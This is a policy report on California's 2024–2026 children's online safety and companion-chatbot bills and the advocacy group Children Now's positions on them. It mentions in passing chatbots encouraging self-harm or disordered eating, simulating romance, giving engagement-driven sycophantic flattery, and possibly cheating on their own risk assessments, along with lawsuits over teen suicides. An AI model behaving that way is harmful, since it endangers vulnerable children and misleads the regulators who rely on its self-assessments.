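AB 1043 could make SB 243 more effective. Several of SB 243's protections, including the three-hour break reminders and the limits on sexual content, apply only to users whom the company knows to be minors. Once a chatbot company receives the answer "13 to 15", it can no longer plausibly claim that it did not know the user was a minor. AB 1043 does not itself regulate what the chatbot may say, and a false age at setup could leave a child without those protections.

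Coverage is weaker outside apps. What a company learns through its app also applies when the child creates an account or logs in on the company's website. But a chatbot that exists only as a website receives no signal, and a company receives none for a child who has never installed its app. Narrowing the coverage of websites satisfied EFF but left a gap in the protection that Children Now wanted to extend.

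A chatbot inside another product, such as a messaging app, is not a separate application under the amended law. The signal goes to the developer of the host app. If another company supplies the chatbot, the law is unclear about how that company would learn the child's age.

### The online safety bills of 2024

Children Now is not on any of the three supporter lists checked for the 2024 session. One list is for SB 976, on addictive feeds, and the other two are for AB 1949, on children's data.

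| Bill (author) | Main proposal | Children Now's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 976 (Skinner) | Parental consent before a platform gives a minor an addictive feed | Not found among 36 supporters in an Assembly analysis | Newsom signed it on September 20, 2024 |
| AB 1949 (Wicks) | Consent before businesses collect or use minors' data | Not found in one Assembly and one Senate list | Newsom vetoed it on September 28, 2024 |
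| AB 3172 (Lowenthal) | Larger payments from social media platforms whose carelessness harms a child | Not established | The Senate shelved it on August 31, 2024 |
| AB 3080 (Alanis) | Age checks for pornographic websites and sellers of products illegal for minors | Not established | It died in the Senate Appropriations Committee |

Children Now was missing from the supporters of SB 976, a major bill that Common Sense Media (2024) called probably the year's most important for children and families. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed supporters including school officials, psychologists, child psychiatrists and the Children's Advocacy Institute. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced in *Governor Newsom signs landmark bill to protect kids from social media addiction* (2024) that the law also limits notifications at night and during school hours.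 A federal court soon blocked parts of the law on free speech grounds. The court did not block the age rules because it considered a challenge to them premature, and the case was still under way in July 2025.

Those age rules could make AB 1043 more important. From January 2027, SB 976 protects all users unless a platform has reasonably determined that they are not minors. The Attorney General's regulations govern how platforms can determine this, and an age signal from the user's phone would be an obvious option.

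AB 1949 was the closest forerunner of AB 1043, and Wicks wrote both. Her first version dropped the requirement that a business actually know a child's age. EFF replied that companies would then protect themselves by collecting more data about everyone, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that Wicks restored the requirement in the Senate and also required businesses to accept a signal that a user was under 18.

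Newsom vetoed AB 1949, sponsored by Attorney General Rob Bonta, because it would have required businesses to distinguish adults from minors whenever they collected data, and he thought the effects would be hard to predict. A year later, Children Now sponsored AB 1043, which moved that task to device setup.

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 3172. *Social media platforms* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill under which a platform that negligently harmed a child could owe $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child. By August, the bill covered only platforms that knowingly and willfully failed a child, according to CalMatters' *AB 3172*. The Senate did not hold a final vote on this narrower version.

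### The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act

Wicks also wrote AB 2273, which created the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The act applies to online services that children are likely to use, even if adults use them too. A business may not use a child's personal information in ways it knows, or has reason to know, will seriously harm the child's health or well-being. It may not use manipulative designs to get children to reveal more data than the service needs. It must estimate its users' ages with reasonable certainty or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children.

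NetChoice, a technology trade association, challenged the act under the First Amendment, and in 2025 a federal district court blocked much of it. The court found that the age rule forced businesses either to collect more private information to estimate users' ages or to treat every user as a child, which would limit what adults could read and say. It also found that California had not shown that the rule protected children's privacy or that no less restrictive measure would work. The order was in force in July 2025, but later rulings may have changed it.

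AB 1043 avoids part of this problem because an app can learn a user's age range without running its own age check. But the bill does not settle whether the state may then require the app to treat younger users differently.

No document checked shows Children Now supporting AB 2273, the Design Code Act, in 2022 or joining a court brief to defend it. Its interest in the act first appears on record in 2026, when it sponsored a bill to update the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, did file briefs defending both the act and SB 976, according to its *Letter of Support if Amended AB 1709 Redlines Attached* (2026).

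## Where did Children Now stand in the 2026 fight over chatbot rules?

Children Now supported SB 1119, the companion chatbot bill that Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, and urged legislators to strengthen it. It also criticized an earlier ballot initiative on chatbot rules, backed by Common Sense Media and OpenAI. Newsom signed AB 1709, a social media law for children under 16, on the same day as SB 1119. In March, a Children Now director had doubts about an age cutoff, but the organization's position on the final version of AB 1709 is not established.

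### Two ballot initiatives become one

A ballot initiative is a proposed law that goes directly to voters if enough of them sign a petition. Common Sense Media proposed one in the fall of 2025, soon after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, with limits similar to that bill's on the chatbots children could use. In December OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed its own initiative, which largely repeated SB 243. If voters had approved both, the one with more votes would have won, according to CalMatters. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger rules.

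The two sides merged their proposals on January 9, 2026, as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. As Common Sense Media (2026) described it, the measure would have required AI companies to:

- use age assurance to tell children from adults, and apply protective settings to everyone under 18;
- keep chatbots from making children emotionally dependent, simulating romance with them or passing as human;
- guard against content that promotes self-harm, eating disorders, violence or sexually explicit acts;
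- give parents controls, and alert them if a child shows signs of self-harm;
- stop advertising aimed at children, and get a parent's consent before selling or sharing a child's data;
- assess risks to children every year and undergo independent audits.

The merger dropped two parts of Common Sense Media's original proposal: a ban on student smartphones in schools and a rule that would have kept minors from using any chatbot capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk. Like AB 1064, that rule depended on what a chatbot could do.

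Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company valued Common Sense Media's credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over suicides. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, cited polls showing strong bipartisan support for AI protections and said he would use whatever route got those protections into law.

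### The case against the initiative

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, two groups that had sponsored AI bills, warned legislators in a letter that the measure would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in California law. They also objected that it protected children only from "severe harms", a term whose definition left out mental or emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. On their reading, a company might not be liable if its chatbot deeply distressed a child.

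John Bennett, who directs CITED, also objected to how the measure came about. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he told reporters that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been working together on legislation. He added that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called the merger a breakthrough but did not want the rules in the state constitution, where they would be difficult to update.

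Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not directly answer the points about liability. In its summary of the measure, the group mentions enforcement by the Attorney General but no right for families to sue. AB 1064, which it had sponsored, included that right. The critics therefore had good grounds for saying the initiative was weaker on enforcement.

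In a March letter, a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely. EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for its own products. The groups noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. They also cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, though that figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes things worse.

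Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the campaign on hold. On March 26, Steyer used Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026) to endorse a new bill by Padilla and Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks.

No document checked shows Children Now signing the March letter or joining the campaign for or against the initiative. But its letter supporting SB 1119 said the initiative had "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement, according to an analysis by staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The analysis was for a July 1 hearing, by which time the campaign was already on hold. The quotation is good evidence of what Children Now thought of the initiative, but it does not show that the group helped stop it.

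### What SB 1119 and AB 2023 would add

Padilla carried SB 1119 in the Senate, and Wicks and Bauer-Kahan carried AB 2023 in the Assembly. The two bills were identical in April. Their framework came from the initiative, and their definition of a companion chatbot came from SB 243.

SB 243 mainly requires warnings, reminders and a suicide protocol. SB 1119 goes further by regulating how a chatbot behaves with a child and how long the child can use it. In the version of June 25, companies had until July 1, 2027 to introduce:

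- default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, with no push notifications at certain times;
- automatic deletion of a child's conversations within 48 hours, unless a parent agrees to let the chatbot remember them;
- alerts to a parent within 12 hours when a linked child's account shows a substantial risk of harm;
- measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, drinking or disordered eating, claiming to be conscious, or discouraging the child from taking breaks;
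- measures against "excessively sycophantic" replies, which means flattery that keeps children engaged and is likely to undermine their ability to make their own decisions;
- a yearly assessment of the risks to children.

Only a parent could change the default limits. The bill also banned using children's data to target them with advertising, and required annual audits whose results would go to the Attorney General. Prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffered actual harm could sue, or their parents could sue on their behalf.

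Companies would use AB 1043's age signals to identify which users were children. Under the June text of AB 2023, a company could instead give every user the main protections meant for children, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026).

AB 1064 would have barred the company from offering its chatbot to the 15-year-old who tells it that she has skipped lunch all week. The June version of SB 1119 would allow it, but unless a parent had changed the settings, the chatbot would not remember what she had said about her body in earlier weeks. It would also end the conversation after an hour. If it praised her for skipping meals, the company would probably have broken the rule on disordered eating. Her mother might receive an alert, but only if their accounts were linked.

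This approach addresses Newsom's complaint that AB 1064 might amount to a ban. But the June version still called for measures that "prevent" harmful replies, while SB 243 requires only reasonable measures against sexual content. Courts may have to decide whether a company with good safeguards is liable when one of them fails.

### Who supported the chatbot bills

Children Now was one of five registered supporters of SB 1119 when the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee heard the bill on April 20. The others were CITED, Encode, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Transparency Coalition.ai. By July 1 the bill had ten registered supporters, including Common Sense Media and the Los Angeles Unified School District.

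Assembly staff singled out Children Now and Encode as supporters who wanted a stronger bill. The staff did not say which changes Children Now had requested. It is unclear whether Children Now also registered support for AB 2023.

Other children's advocates were harder to satisfy. The Children's Advocacy Institute, based at the University of San Diego School of Law, opposed SB 1119 in April. It argued that the bill did not stop companies from manipulating children's emotions to keep them coming back, that it should cover more than severe emotional harm, and that an AI system might cheat on its own risk assessment. By July the institute had offered to support SB 1119 if Padilla added parts of a New York bill based on the language of AB 1064. CFT, an educators' union, wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate affection or friendship with children.

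These groups had identified a real gap in the June version of SB 1119, which banned obscene material and claims of being human but did not expressly ban simulated romance or friendship. The initiative, as its backers described it, would have stopped chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. In that respect the initiative was stronger, even though the bill gave families more power to enforce its rules.

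The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it. They said companies could not predict what would cause "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child", because children differ so much in age and resilience. They also considered the sycophancy rule subjective and the audits too costly. TechNet pointed out that a two-hour limit would apply to a 17-year-old using a general-purpose chatbot for schoolwork. Only a parent could lift the limit, so it would remain for students whose parents were absent or unwilling.

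American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the sycophancy rule might violate the First Amendment. Assembly staff argued that the state may restrict an AI system "operating on its own" because its words are not a person's speech. They cited the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, in which a Florida judge rejected a request to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. That case has since settled, and staff acknowledged that courts were only beginning to deal with the question.

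### What became of the two bills

The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 to 0. The Assembly passed AB 2023 by 66 to 8 on May 26, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). Maria Raine, whose son Adam died in 2025, testified for the bills and joined their authors at a press conference, according to *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks.

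At Padilla's request, the Senate moved AB 2023 to its inactive file on August 30, probably because the legislature needed only one of the two bills. SB 1119 became law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine and includes time limits for minors, mental health resources and safety plans. Companies must also alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and can be held legally liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools."

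### The dispute over a social media age limit

Legislators were also considering whether to keep children under 16 off social media, as Australia had done. For a Politico newsletter on March 2, Katzenberger, Mui and Hrehor (2026) asked seven experts at online safety groups about the idea, and only two supported it.

Lishaun Francis of Children Now worried that a simple cutoff at 16 might leave older teenagers exposed to addictive products while their brains were still developing, and would cut younger ones off from information. She was "willing to entertain" age limits if the policy followed public health best practices and held platforms accountable.

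A higher age limit would address one of her concerns by protecting 17-year-olds, but it would worsen the other by cutting even more teenagers off from information. Rules on the design of social media could address both by making the products safer without keeping anyone out.

Sebastian Mahal, co-chair of the youth-led group Design It For Us, was more firmly opposed. He argued that a blanket ban "restricts access instead of addressing the root problems", and asked Newsom to regulate the design of social media and AI products. Ed Howard of the Children's Advocacy Institute had concluded that age limits were the only answer, because the companies would never cooperate in making their platforms safe. He cited internal Meta communications from a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs alleged that staff had compared Instagram to addictive drugs. Meta said the quotes were taken out of context.

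Steyer also favored age limits and said he had pressed Australian officials for them as early as two years before. Supporters also made the practical argument that courts had blocked the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act and parts of another California law on platform design. But an age limit can face the same free speech objections. In June, EPIC (2026) warned that courts would probably strike down the proposed ban and set a precedent that would hurt later efforts to protect children.

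The bill was AB 1709, by Assembly member Josh Lowenthal. The version the Assembly passed in May barred children under 16 from holding accounts on platforms with addictive feeds, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709 to Protect Children Under* (2026). California Legislature staff reported that the ACLU's California branch, LGBT advocacy organizations and technology industry groups had opposed the ban in committee.

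The final version was less strict, letting platforms either remove addictive features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, for users under 16 or bar those users entirely. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 on August 31, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a co-sponsor of the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation urged Newsom to veto it, arguing that it defined addictive features so broadly that it would still work as a ban.

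The change partly met Francis's concern about access to information, because a platform can now keep younger teenagers as users if it changes its design. It did not address her other concern, since the new protections still end at 16.
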